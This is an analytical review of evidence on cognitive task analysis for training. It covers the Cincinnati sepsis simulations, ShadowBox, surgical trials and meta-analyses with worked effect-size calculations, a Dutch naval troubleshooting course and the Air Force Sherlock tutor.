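| Scenario | It is 2 a.m. The baby's girth is up slightly and it has paused in its breathing twice. Three other babies need feeding. What do you do? | Learners must notice and weigh several things at once. |

A table of cues can be short. In an example from Sieck's *What is Cognitive Task Analysis?*, experienced paramedics identified people having heart attacks before the full symptoms appeared by noticing changes in skin tone, skin temperature, breathing and mental state. Course designers turned these cues into teaching materials for new paramedics.

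A rule is the better choice when the designer can say what to look for and a beginner can recognise it. The instruction sheet for sexing chicks worked in about a minute because most people can already tell a round bump from a flat one. But the National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that training which simply links actions to conditions typically produces skills that don't transfer to new situations, partly because the trainee hasn't learned to recognise the conditions.

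Suppose the rule is to suspect sepsis when a child's hands are cold and the skin is slow to regain its colour after being pressed. A trainee can memorise this and still not know how cold or how slow. The trainee can't learn that from the words, and needs to feel some cold hands and find out which children were ill. Trainees also need this kind of practice when a cue matters only in combination with others, or when it is obvious once pointed out but easy to miss on a busy ward.

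Practice on cases depends on accurate feedback. Mine detection suits this training because the instructor knows where the targets are. Accurate feedback is harder to arrange in fields where outcomes take years to appear or where nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. In most courses it makes sense to explain the rule and the reason for it, then have learners practise on cases, as the soldiers did with Staszewski's search technique. Combining explanation with practice makes results harder to interpret, however. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier trials of CTA-based teaching did not separate the source of the content from the design of the lesson.

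### The Cincinnati sepsis project

A team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center used incident interviews to build a course on recognising sepsis. Militello taught the hospital's clinicians and researchers to conduct CDM interviews and led the analysis. The team interviewed six experienced doctors, four senior trainees and four interns about patients who had, or might have had, sepsis. The 14 interviews produced 23 incidents. The experienced doctors talked more than the novices about testing hypotheses and noticing that something had not gone as expected.

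At least two analysts listed the cues in each incident and then met to agree on a list. One cue was capillary refill, the speed at which pressed skin regains its colour, which indicates how well blood is reaching the hands and feet. The doctors assessed it in different ways, and the team drew up an inventory of all the cues they described rather than choosing one method.

The team then wrote six scenarios for the hospital's simulator, where trainees treat a mannequin in a room set up as an emergency department. Five were about sepsis. In one of these, the child seems to have only a shortage of fluid in the bloodstream, until further information suggests sepsis. The trainee then has to abandon a reasonable first guess, much as the experienced doctors had described doing. In the sixth, the child has an abnormally fast heart rhythm that a doctor could easily mistake for sepsis.

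Some of the cues were hard to reproduce, and simulations had usually left them out. Before a session, staff wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice to make them feel cold. A voice modulator let the trainer speak through the mannequin as an infant, a toddler or a schoolchild, because a change in a child's mental state is another cue. Trainees interpreted skin colour and capillary refill from videos and pictures. If the trainer had told them that refill was slow, they would not have practised the judgment that the interviews had identified as difficult.

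The team also started the new scenarios earlier in the illness, because in several of the incidents the child had deteriorated slowly and the early signs were easy to miss. Simulations of sepsis typically start when the child is already very ill.

### What the validation tested

Before the scenarios went into the training programme, Geis and colleagues tested them on doctors with different levels of experience and published the study in 2018 as *A validation argument for a simulation based training course*. Eighteen doctors each went through three simulations with sepsis and one without, so that sepsis would not always be the right answer. The doctors recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 sepsis simulations (35 per cent).

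If the scenarios call on real expertise, experienced doctors should do better than novices. The odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times as high for experts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8. If novices recognised 25 per cent of cases, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that experts recognised 46 per cent, and the ends of the interval would mean 14 and 82 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with experts being much better than novices or somewhat worse. Militello overstates it by calling it evidence that experienced doctors were more likely to recognise sepsis.

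Doctors who recognised sepsis also tended to get higher ratings for their overall management of the patient (odds ratio 4.1, interval 1.7 to 10.0). This result is firmer but unsurprising, since a doctor who hasn't thought of sepsis is unlikely to treat it well.

The low recognition rate may mean that the scenarios are as difficult as real early sepsis, or that the mannequin still lacks something a doctor would notice in a child. A test can also be too easy. When Militello's group evaluated an app for training people to correct badly applied tourniquets, nearly everyone passed the physical test, including those who had not used the app, because the mistake was so obvious.

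Experts can also check a scenario by reading it. In *Construction and validation of a scenario for recognizing sepsis by nursing students*, Nogueira and Magro (2023) asked expert judges to rate their scenario, counted agreement of at least 80 per cent as sufficient, and revised some unclear wording. Judges can catch a medical error this way, but reading a scenario is a poor test of whether trainees will find the right parts difficult.

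None of this tests whether the Cincinnati training works, because the validation study did not compare doctors who had taken the course with doctors who had not. Militello nevertheless writes that the training improved sepsis recognition and patient outcomes. Her evidence is that the hospital kept using the scenarios, in 45 two-hour sessions a year, and that teaching staff said the trainees had become better at recognising sepsis. Her source for the hospital's experience with the training is a message from Geis, who worked on the project.

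She also notes that the hospital later had a series of missed sepsis cases in units that the trained doctors didn't cover, and suggests this was a natural experiment. But those units had different patients and staff, and she gives no rate of missed cases for either group of units. Militello concedes that nobody can know for certain. The hospital has since extended the training to nurses, so it evidently finds the scenarios useful, and they may well help patients. This weakness isn't unique to Cincinnati, as the review *Sepsis and Clinical Simulation* found few high-quality studies of simulation for teaching about sepsis.

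### ShadowBox: comparing reasons with a panel of experts

ShadowBox lets trainees practise on cases without the experts present. It is cheaper than a simulator session, which needs a room, equipment and several staff. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein and Borders (2016), who both work for the company that develops ShadowBox, describe the method and report three trials in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*.

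Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank three to six options and write down their reasons. The options may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for. Trainees then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and write down what the experts noticed that they had missed. If the panel disagreed and the designers could not resolve the disagreement, trainees also see the minority view.

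Most of the learning is supposed to come from comparing reasons, while the ranking mainly keeps people interested. Klein and Borders cite a 1950 study in which students who did badly on multiple-choice tests read think-aloud records from successful students. Their scores improved, although nobody told them what to do differently. The researchers thought advice would stick better if the students worked it out themselves.

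Asking about priorities and cues may work better than asking about actions. When Klein's group used ShadowBox with child protection workers, the workers tended to follow official guidelines when asked what to do. Questions about priorities, and especially about which cues to watch, separated the highly skilled workers from the merely competent ones much more sharply.

In the military trials, the scenarios involved dealing with civilians. Earlier interviews with 19 police officers and 22 soldiers who were good at this had shown that they treated every encounter as a chance to gain trust, as well as staying safe and completing the mission. In one scenario, the trainee had to calm a crowd after Marines had accidentally fired into it and injured three children.

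Each trial measured how closely trainees' rankings matched the panel's. The military studies reported the share of decision points at which a trainee's first choice matched the panel's, and Hintze used a different scoring method.

| Trainees | Saw the experts' answers? | First scenario | Fourth scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 new fire officers | Yes | not compared | 86.9 |
| 15 new fire officers | No | not compared | 73.6 |
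| 29 Marines | Yes | 46% | 59% |
| 31 Marines | No | no significant difference from the other Marines | 44% |
| 30 Army lieutenants | Yes | 48% | 58% |

Hintze led the discussions himself and didn't adjust for how well the two groups did at the start, so some of the difference between them may have existed beforehand. The Marines trained for about three hours without any discussion. The feedback group finished 34 per cent ahead of the other group, with 59 against 44. Klein and Borders give this difference as 28 per cent, but that figure is the feedback group's own improvement. With three or four decision points in a scenario, that improvement is roughly one more choice matching the experts' for every two scenarios. Eight of the 29 moved further from the experts.

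The paper also reports that Marines at each of the two bases were randomly assigned, yet everyone who received feedback was at Camp Lejeune. The groups without feedback scored similarly at the two bases, which reduces the concern but doesn't make the comparison properly randomised.

The lieutenants worked alone on tablets and took 47 minutes on average. Ten of the 30 got worse. The study had no comparison group, and everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the last may have been easier. Klein and Borders reply that the first and last scenarios had produced similar scores among the Marines.

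The military panel began with eight experts, but the researchers dropped five because their answers didn't fit the trust-building approach. Those five had long combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. When the remaining three disagreed, the opinion of two became the standard. Dropping the five is defensible if the aim was to teach an approach that the interviews had already identified. But it means the trials measured whether trainees adopted that approach, and they can't show that the five were wrong about what works.

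Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the panel translates into job performance. They also believe, though they have no data, that a small group discussing a scenario with a skilled facilitator would learn more than people using ShadowBox. They recommend ShadowBox because few organisations have enough skilled facilitators, and a mediocre one can make a good scenario disappointing.

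## Whether learners do better with training built this way

Neither the Cincinnati study nor the ShadowBox trials compared training based on CTA with ordinary training in the same subject. Other studies have, many of them small trials with surgeons. In most of these studies, the learners who got CTA-based training did better, often by a wide margin. It is much harder to tell how much of the margin came from what the experts revealed and how much from having a better-prepared course or, in some cases, any course at all.

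### How an effect size works

One trial may score learners out of 14 and another out of 50. An effect size puts their results on the same scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to improve the learning* (Sullivan, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial of CTA-based training in percutaneous tracheostomy, in which a surgeon makes an opening into the windpipe through the front of the neck. The researchers randomly assigned nine surgical residents (doctors training as surgeons) to a CTA-based curriculum and 11 to the traditional one. Six months later, the CTA group scored an average of 39.4 on the procedure (standard deviation 4.2), and the traditional group averaged 31.8 (standard deviation 5.8).

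The first step is to combine the two standard deviations, giving a little more weight to the larger group:

√[(8 × 4.2² + 10 × 5.8²) ÷ 18] = 5.15

The difference of 7.6 points divided by 5.15 is 1.476, a figure called Cohen's d. Small samples exaggerate d slightly, so Hedges' g shrinks it by a factor that depends on the number of people, here 20:

g = 1.476 × [1 − 3 ÷ (4 × 20 − 9)] = 1.413

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 1.413 means the average CTA-trained resident did better than 92 per cent of the comparison group. With a g of 0, the figure would be 50 per cent. Researchers conventionally call a g above 0.8 large.

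With only 20 people, the estimate is rough, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.4. An effect size also depends on how much the learners' scores vary. If the scores had been twice as spread out, the same 7.6 points would give a g of only about 0.7, although the residents would have gained just as much.

### The 2013 meta-analysis

In 2013 Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 20 studies comparing CTA-based training with training not based on CTA. Across 56 comparisons, the mean effect size (g) was 0.871. At that effect size, the average CTA-trained learner did better than about 81 per cent of the comparison group.

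The 56 results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.846, almost as large as the mean. If they followed a bell curve, about 15 per cent would fall below zero, meaning that the CTA-trained learners did worse. Some of this variation is chance, because a trial with ten people in each group can easily miss the true effect by half a standard deviation.

The results also differed by setting. The mean was 1.439 in military training, 0.732 in medicine and −0.171 in government work outside the military.

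An average of 0.871 is high for research on training. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) found average effects of 0.60 to 0.63 for training in organisations, whether researchers measured trainees' opinions, learning, behaviour at work or results for the organisation. One would expect the 2013 figure to be smaller than these, because it measures whether one kind of training works better than another rather than whether training works. Similarly, Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the Impact of Training on Transfer*, looked at six methods of training complex cognitive skills and found small to moderate benefits for three. CTA may be unusually effective, but the size of the average is also a reason to check how Tofel-Grehl and Feldon reached it.

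### Averaging the results in other ways

The analysis treats the 56 results as independent, but several often came from the same learners. A group that does well on one test will usually do well on the next, so a second result from that group adds less information than a result from a new group would. Studies that reported more results also count for more, even if they were no better.

Tofel-Grehl and Feldon list the results in a table, so readers can average them differently. The first figure below is theirs, and the other three are approximate recalculations.

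| How the results are combined | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 56 results | 0.871 |
| One average per study, then the mean of the 20 studies | about 0.99 |
| One average per study, then the median | about 0.86 |
| One average per study, weighted by number of participants | about 0.69 |

The second figure is higher than the first because the studies that reported many results tended to find smaller effects. The last is lower because the larger studies also tended to find smaller effects. This link between study size and effect size is common when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, but it doesn't prove that happened here, because the larger studies also involved teaching different subjects.

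Treating the 56 results as independent also makes the average look more precise than it is. Dividing the standard deviation of 0.846 by the square root of 56 gives a standard error of 0.11 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.09. If the 20 studies are counted instead, and their averages vary about as much as the single results did, the interval around 0.99 runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, which is nearly twice as wide but still well above zero. CTA-trained learners therefore probably did do better on average in these studies, but the 0.871 figure should be rounded to 0.9.

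There may be only 19 studies, because the table's separate entries for "Campbell" and "Tirapelle" appear to be one trial. Leslie Tirapelle co-authored Campbell's cricothyrotomy trial and wrote a thesis on CTA-based surgical training at the same university. A later meta-analysis, *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021), excluded the thesis as a duplicate of published work.

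Tofel-Grehl and Feldon also averaged the results by CTA method, getting 0.329 for the critical decision method and 1.598 for PARI. This almost fivefold difference is weak evidence that PARI is better, because each average seems to come from very few studies. The first matches the average of four results, all from one study of surgical residents led by Debra DaRosa. The second matches the average of three military studies, and it falls to about 1.0 without Schaafstal and Schraagen's troubleshooting course.

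The table can't rank the methods because it compares one programme for surgeons with three for military personnel. The trainees had different jobs to learn and different courses to improve on. The high averages for PARI and for military training also come partly from the same studies, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

### Three trials with surgical trainees

In a trial published in 2004, George Velmahos and colleagues taught new surgical interns to insert a central venous catheter, a tube that goes into a large vein. They randomly assigned 12 of the 26 interns to a three-hour course based on CTA, spent mostly practicing on models. The other 14 learned in the usual way, from more senior trainees on the wards. Within two and a half months, every intern had inserted a catheter in a critically ill patient while an assessor scored them on a 14-item checklist.

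The interns who had taken the course averaged 12.6 on the checklist, compared with 7.5 for the others, an effect size of g = 2.77. On a 15-question multiple-choice test, the course group rose from 7.33 to 11 and the others from 8 to 8.64. The course group also needed about half as many attempts to find the vein (3.3 compared with 6.4), but they were not significantly faster.

This trial is unusually valuable because it involved real patients. Edwards and colleagues note that it was the only one of their 12 studies to report outcomes directly related to patient care. The larger group, which did not take the course, had two complications, and the other group had none. But if exactly two of the 26 interns were going to have a complication, chance alone would put both in the larger group 28 per cent of the time.

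The tracheostomy trial tested whether the advantage lasted. At one month the CTA group scored 43.5 and the other group 35.2, a g of 2.09. By six months the CTA group had lost 4.1 points and the other group 3.4, so the CTA curriculum didn't prevent forgetting, but the CTA group was still ahead because it had started from a higher level. Sullivan and colleagues also scored the residents' cognitive strategies, and the CTA group again did better, scoring 25.4 to the other group's 19.2.

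Campbell and colleagues came closest to changing only the content. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to one of two sessions on cricothyrotomy, the emergency airway operation. Both groups had a slide lecture, watched a demonstration on a model and then practised with feedback. The CTA group's slides, script and practice aid came from the interviews with six trauma surgeons. The ordinary lecture was a fair comparison, covering when to operate and when not to, the equipment, common pitfalls and complications, and the steps of the procedure, with pictures.

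Surgeons who didn't know which group each learner was in then watched them operate on a model. The CTA group averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the comparison group 15.14, a g of 1.05. On a written test of the actions and decisions needed, the CTA group scored 18.17 and the comparison group 16.71, a g of 0.45. This difference was not significant, but Edwards and colleagues go too far in calling the groups equivalent on this measure. With so few people, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, which is consistent with either no gain in knowledge or a large one.

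The CTA group was also more confident. The widest gap was on recognising when not to operate, the kind of decision CTA is meant to bring out, where they rated themselves 9.00 out of 10 and the others 5.14. But these ratings measure confidence, not skill, and the table of ratings lists 10 people in one group and 21 in the other, although the trial had 12 and 14. The paper also gives the written test's maximum before the lesson as 17, yet the CTA group's average on the matching test afterwards was higher than that. Neither discrepancy affects the checklist scores, but they make the rest of the reporting seem less reliable.

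### Weak and negative results

Some of the studies in the 2013 analysis found little or no benefit. One was Isabelle Van Herzeele's trial, which used a simulator to train people in operations inside blood vessels. Another concerned South Carolina's programme for SNAP, the American food-assistance scheme, and seems to explain the negative average (g = −0.171) for government work outside the military. At that value, the average CTA-trained person did better than about 43 per cent of the comparison group, so any harm was slight. Perhaps there was less tacit knowledge to recover because much of the work in a benefits programme follows written rules. This is only a guess, and a single programme is weak evidence about government training in general.

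The biology study deserves more weight than either. *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction* (Feldon, Timmer and colleagues, 2010) examined the quality of students' laboratory reports and student retention. The 298 students in the 2013 analysis outnumber the participants in any of the three surgical trials by more than ten to one. The margin of error on an effect size is roughly 0.2 either way with two groups of about 150, and roughly 0.9 with two groups of ten. The study's average effect was weak, which is much of the reason the weighted mean is as low as 0.69.

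The true effect may still be stronger for other skills. Writing a good laboratory report is a broad skill that students pick up over many weeks and from many sources, while a cricothyrotomy has a fixed sequence that a single lesson can cover, so a missing step is easy to supply. But most of the expertise people want, such as the nurse's judgment about a sick baby, looks more like report writing.

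### Better content or a better course

All three surgical trials used CTA, but their comparison groups received very different amounts of teaching.

| Trial | What the comparison group received | Performance measure | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velmahos and colleagues | The usual teaching on the wards, with no course | Checklist with a real patient | 2.77 |
| Sullivan and colleagues | The traditional curriculum | Procedure score at one month | 2.09 |
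| Campbell and colleagues | A similar lecture, demonstration and practice session | Checklist on a model | 1.05 |

The effect is smaller in the trials with fairer comparisons. Three small trials of three different procedures can't establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if much of the benefit came from the teaching itself. The catheter trial shows only that three hours of well-designed practice is better than none. A course written by a competent surgeon without any interviews might have done nearly as well.

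More teaching can't explain all of the gains, though. Novices got a good deal better at sexing chicks after reading the instruction sheet for a minute, and in Campbell's trial both groups had a full session.

Even in that study, the two groups had different instructors. The CTA group's instructor was one of the surgeons whom the researchers had interviewed, and had reviewed all the CTA materials beforehand. The other instructor had done neither. The researchers matched the two for experience and student evaluations, but a surgeon who has just spent hours analyzing an operation may teach it better with any slides. A different surgeon using the CTA slides might not get the same result.

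Unequal preparation is a related problem. A CTA-based lesson typically goes through several rounds of interviews, merging and correction, while the comparison lesson is usually whatever the department already had. An ordinary course might also improve if six experts revised it twice. In the ACTA evaluation, students who interviewed experts without learning the method did about as well as those who had learned it. Feldon and Stowe's warning about confusing content with lesson design also applies here.

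The tests may also favour the CTA groups. In Campbell's trial the researchers made the scoring checklist from the merged interviews, then made the slides, script and practice aid from the checklist. So the CTA group practised with a version of the marking scheme. The checklist also included an item for doing every step in the right order, which meant the order the interviewed surgeons had agreed on. A learner who followed the ordinary lecture perfectly could lose marks for leaving out something the lecture never mentioned.

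Scoring learners on the steps identified by the analysis is reasonable, because a test should cover what matters and the surgeons thought these steps did. But it assumes that the analysis was right, which the trial was partly meant to test. If the surgeons had described a few pointless habits in the interviews, the CTA group would have learned them and scored higher for it.

Outcomes that don't depend on the analysis avoid this problem. The number of attempts to find a vein is a good one, because fewer attempts are better for the patient regardless of what the experts said in their interviews. On that measure the catheter course had a g of about 0.9, much less than its 2.77 on the checklist. However, this is the trial whose comparison group had no course.

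A cleaner trial would give two teams the same number of hours to prepare lessons of the same length and format, one using CTA and the other using experts' ordinary explanations. Teachers who had not helped prepare the lessons would teach both sets. The researchers would then compare the learners on a measure that neither team had devised, such as complications or the number of attempts. None of these three trials did all of this.

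### Trials and reviews since 2013

The most recent pooled estimates come from the meta-analysis by Edwards and colleagues, which covers only surgery. Its search ran to February 2021 and found 12 studies with 327 participants. In randomised trials that compared CTA-based with conventional training, the pooled effect was 1.36 for knowledge and 2.06 for technical performance, both much higher than the 0.732 that Tofel-Grehl and Feldon reported for medicine.

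Taken literally, an effect size of 2.06 means the average CTA-trained surgeon outperformed 98 per cent of those trained conventionally. But each estimate rests on four small trials, and the interval for technical performance runs from 1.17 to 2.96. At least two of the four performance trials date from before 2013 and come from the same group of trials by Velmahos, Sullivan and Campbell, so the higher number is only partly new evidence.

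The choice of trials also raised the estimate. The estimate of 2.06 excludes a 2005 trial by Bathalon and colleagues, in which CTA-based training in cricothyrotomy made no significant difference for medical students. Including it lowers the estimate to 1.58 and widens the interval to between 0.31 and 2.85. Another trial with students, by Kowalewski and colleagues, found no difference in how well they removed a gallbladder on a simulator or model. Neither estimate includes that trial because it didn't use the right kind of rating scale.

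Edwards and colleagues suggest that students lack the background to benefit, while trainees can fit the new material into what they already know. This is plausible, since advice about a decision is hard to use if you have never held the instruments. But the two student trials also differ from the others in that neither reported how the CTA was done. The training may have failed because the analysis was poor or minimal. The 2005 trial also combined CTA with the study of body movement and with mental imagery, in which learners rehearse a procedure in their heads. A 2025 review of mental imagery, *Cognitive simulation for the procedural skills learning of medical students*, counts the same trial as a success because of its movement and imagery training.

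Students have also benefited in at least one trial. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a 2021 review of six randomised trials with 213 people, includes one in which 100 medical students learned a wrist operation. Those who used Touch Surgery, a phone app that takes users through the steps of an operation, averaged 89.3 per cent on a multiple-choice test, compared with 75.6 per cent for those who watched a video lecture. This suggests that students can gain knowledge from such training, which is consistent with the finding that their manual performance was no better. Three of the six trials used Touch Surgery, and Edwards and colleagues found that the studies of it in their own review gave no details of how its makers had derived the CTA content.

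The newer trials still make unfair comparisons. In one, 16 residents learned to examine a knee through a narrow camera. Half used a web-based CTA tool, and the other half got no additional learning materials. The trial still scored five out of five on the Jadad scale, which rates how well a trial handled randomisation, blinding and people dropping out, but doesn't penalise it for giving the comparison group nothing extra. In a second trial by the same team, on repairing a broken thigh bone, the CTA group had an interactive multimedia tool and the comparison group had an operating manual.

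Some evidence suggests that the medium may not matter much. In a trial by Shariff and colleagues, people who learned CTA-based material at a study day did as well as those who used a multimedia version. This suggests that multimedia has little advantage over a good day's teaching, but it doesn't show that the same is true when multimedia is compared with a manual.

Many of the reviewers had also worked on the trials. Two of the five people who wrote the 2021 meta-analysis, Kartik Logishetty and Justin Cobb, had run one of its trials, on hip replacement. Ahmad, Bhattacharyya and Gupte reviewed the field in *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to train Orthopaedic Surgeons* (2020), and two of them had led the knee and thigh-bone trials. Their search returned 33 results, and only seven remained after they removed duplicates and papers on other subjects. In a field this small it is hard to find a qualified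 reviewer who hasn't run a trial, and Feldon was in the same position in 2013. But several favourable reviews of overlapping trials, by overlapping teams, are much weaker evidence than several independent confirmations.

The later work strengthens the evidence that CTA-based courses help surgical trainees do better on tests soon after training. It doesn't justify replacing 0.871 with 2.06, and it adds no evidence about soldiers, nurses or biology students. For a new course that would be compared with a reasonable existing version, the weighted figure of about 0.69 is a more sensible starting point than either, though it too probably includes some benefit from extra preparation and from tests that favored the CTA-based courses.

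The effect on patients is likely to be smaller still. Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, reviewed simulation courses in which trainees have to reach a set standard. Compared with other simulation training, these courses had a large effect on tests of skill, but only a small one on what trainees did in practice and on patient outcomes. There are too few trials of CTA-based training with real patients to calculate equivalent figures.

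## Whether it shortens training, and what it costs

Advocates of CTA often say that it makes training faster as well as better. They may mean that learners reach a given standard in fewer hours, that people do the task more quickly after the course, or that they become experts years earlier. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A longer course can produce people who work faster, for example, and beginners who become competent through a shorter course may still take ten years to become experts.

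### Working faster after the course

The 2013 meta-analysis has no results on how long people took to learn. Two of its 56 results measure how quickly they worked afterwards, with effect sizes of 0.680 in a study by Merrill and 0.542 in Velmahos's catheter trial. Taken at face value, the average CTA-trained learner was quicker than about 75 per cent of the comparison group in Merrill's study and about 70 per cent in Velmahos's. But Velmahos's trial was small, and the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.3).

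Speed isn't always a sign of skill either, as the slow sweeps of the expert mine searchers showed.

### The Dutch naval course

The best evidence that CTA can shorten a course comes from research on Dutch naval technicians, who find and repair faults in electronic equipment. According to *Training of systematic diagnosis*, novices struggled to recall relevant knowledge when they needed it, for instance when thinking of possible causes or deciding how to test one. They also lost track of where they were in the diagnosis and didn't know what to do next.

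The researchers first tried a computer system that gave technicians guidance on strategy. It didn't help, possibly because the technicians weren't good enough at basic troubleshooting. Telling them that it was time to test a possible cause would do little good if they couldn't work out how to test it.

Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*, describe a method that dealt with both difficulties. In two studies, they observed troubleshooting in real settings, interpreted what they saw using earlier research, and designed an approach called structured troubleshooting. It combines a general strategy that applies to any equipment with a breakdown of the particular system into its functions at several levels of detail.

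In an invented example, the top level for a radar might show a transmitter, a receiver and a display. A technician who finds that the display works can ignore its parts and test the other two. If the receiver is at fault, the technician moves down a level and looks only at the receiver's parts. The technician uses the strategy to decide what to do next, and the division into levels limits how much they have to think about at once.

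Technicians who learned structured troubleshooting solved twice as many faults as those trained in the traditional way, and solved them faster. Their training also took less time. *Structured Troubleshooting* (2002), a later conference paper on the method, reports that the traditional training could be 33 per cent shorter without any loss in troubleshooting performance.

A doubling could mean going from two faults in ten to four, or from four to eight, and the difference would matter on a ship. "Without any loss" could also mean either that the shorter course matched the old one or that it matched a full-length version of the new one. Even on the less impressive reading, though, technicians reached the old standard in two-thirds of the time.

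How much of the benefit came from CTA is harder to determine, because the new training was also more practical and closer to the job. An instructor could have cut some theory and added practice without the analysis, but it gave the designers a reason to make these changes. It seems to have helped mainly by identifying what novices lacked, rather than by uncovering cues that experts had failed to mention.

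Some similar evidence comes from computer tutors. Shute (1991) reviewed controlled evaluations of four of them, including one that taught the programming language LISP, and concluded that the tutors sped up learning without lowering the standard people finally reached. But such tutors also give people individual practice and help, so their results can't be credited to cognitive task analysis alone.

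### The shortened company courses

Accounts of CTA's benefits also mention companies that greatly shortened their courses. They usually cite a 1996 article by Richard Clark, who also popularised the 70 per cent figure, and Fred Estes. Clark and Estes described a large European organisation that replaced a two-day safety course with a one-day version based on CTA. When hundreds of employees each spend a day less in class, the company soon makes up the extra time it spent on analysis.

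This is one organisation's experience, reported by two advocates of the method. A company can halve almost any course, and many old courses contain material that nobody would miss. To show that employees learn as much in one day as in two, the company would need to assign them to the two versions at random and give everyone the same test. The Dutch result deserves more weight because the researchers compared how many faults people could solve as well as how long they spent in class.

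### Sherlock and the claim of four years in 25 hours

Sherlock was the US Air Force's computer tutor for aircraft electronics. Lesgold (2017), who led the university team that built it, told an audience that 25 hours of practice on the tutor equalled four years of experience on the job.

Sherlock teaches technicians to find faults in a test station, the large machine they use to check electronic units from F-15 fighters. The trainee sees a simulated station with a unit connected to it. A test fails, and the repair recommended in the manual usually doesn't work, so the trainee has to decide where to measure next. The first version had 34 problems in a fixed order. A trainee who got stuck could ask for up to five levels of hint, from a summary of the steps so far to detailed instructions for the next one.

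Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* reports the first field test of Sherlock, at two Air Force bases. The researchers gave 32 technicians a verbal troubleshooting test, paired those with similar scores, and randomly assigned one of each pair to use Sherlock. Those technicians used it for an average of 20 hours over about three weeks, while the others continued their usual workshop training.

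The groups started at 56 and 53 points. Afterwards the tutored group was about 20 points ahead. The testers did not know who had used Sherlock. The tutored technicians averaged 28 months' experience, but their scores were close to those of skilled airmen who averaged 114 months. Five to six months later, the tutored group was still about 15 points ahead of the control group.

Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, reports a larger evaluation of the second version. After each problem, this version showed trainees an expert's solution beside their own, with the expert's reasons. The 18 tutored technicians and 23 controls averaged 33 months' experience, and 13 master technicians averaged just over ten years. The researchers also tested people on an unfamiliar piece of equipment called Frankenstation.

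| Test | Control group | Tutored group | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verbal problem, familiar equipment | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Second verbal problem, familiar equipment | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Written test, familiar equipment | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Verbal problem, new equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test, new equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

On familiar equipment, the tutored technicians matched or beat people with seven more years in the job. On the new equipment, the masters did better on both tests, though the groups were too small to measure the gaps precisely. The tutored group had closed about three-quarters of the gap between the controls and the masters on the verbal problem, and half of it on the written test. This is impressive transfer for a short course, but it suggests the masters knew useful things that Sherlock hadn't taught.

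The spread of the scores shows that Sherlock mainly helped the weaker technicians. On the first verbal problem, the standard deviation was 37 points in the control group and only 5 in the tutored group. Some technicians in the control group must already have been very good while others struggled badly, but hardly anyone struggled that much after using Sherlock.

The tutored technicians took about as many steps as the controls but did better work. They made fewer mistaken inferences and replaced far fewer parts. Technicians tend to replace parts when they have run out of ideas.

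None of the tests involved repairing a real test station. In the verbal test, technicians think aloud in a structured way, saying what they would do and why. Gott and her colleagues used only two such problems before the training and three afterwards, so they added the written test. The "years of experience" are therefore a gain in points on a fault-finding test, expressed as years, and the test covered the kind of problem that the tutor had drilled.

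The figure of four years also depends on how skill grows. In both evaluations, the experienced technicians had seven to eight more years in the job than the tutored group. If technicians improve for four years and then level off, matching a ten-year veteran's score is equivalent to gaining four years of experience, not seven. The comparison also assumes that experience caused the veterans' scores. Parker describes the experienced airmen as skilled, and weaker technicians may have left the job long before reaching 114 months.

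The best explanation for the comparison is that ordinary work provides very little practice at this skill. Test stations seldom break down. When one does, the workshop's priority is to keep aircraft flying, so the most experienced person usually takes the hard problem instead of the trainee. A technician could easily go four years without meeting 34 difficult faults. In 25 hours over three weeks, Sherlock gave trainees the hard cases that the job would have supplied slowly, if at all. It didn't teach everything a technician learns in four years of full-time work, which is about 8,000 hours.

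That is still very useful, and CTA contributed by identifying what experts knew and where novices went wrong. But the control groups had no simulated practice. Gott acknowledges that the study didn't vary the tutor's features, so it can't show which mattered. An earlier trial suggests that the computer may not have been essential. Gott (1987) reports that apprentices became significantly more efficient at troubleshooting after about six hours with human tutors, who used a similar series of realistic problems.

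### How far anyone can speed up expertise

The US Department of Defense held two workshops on the wider question of accelerated learning. Hoffman and Feltovich (2010) summarise the problem in *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention*: the armed forces want people to become highly proficient sooner, but a good deal of evidence suggests that expertise takes up to ten years, including practice at difficult tasks.

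They conclude that trainers have already accelerated training in two ways. Some have shortened courses without lowering the final standard, and others have brought people to a higher standard than usual, including in complex military jobs. All the demonstrations of higher proficiency involved capturing what the most experienced people knew and turning it into practice problems and scenarios. This is encouraging for CTA, but one of their examples, the training of electronics technicians, is probably Sherlock, so their conclusion is only partly new evidence.

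It also doesn't follow that anyone has turned novices into all-round experts in a fraction of the usual time. The workshops were meant to identify research that needed funding, and some of Hoffman and Feltovich's recommendations concern how to study acceleration properly. The book that followed, *Accelerated Expertise* by Hoffman, Ward and colleagues (2013), warns that none of its general findings about training holds in every case. For each finding, researchers have also found no effect or the opposite effect.

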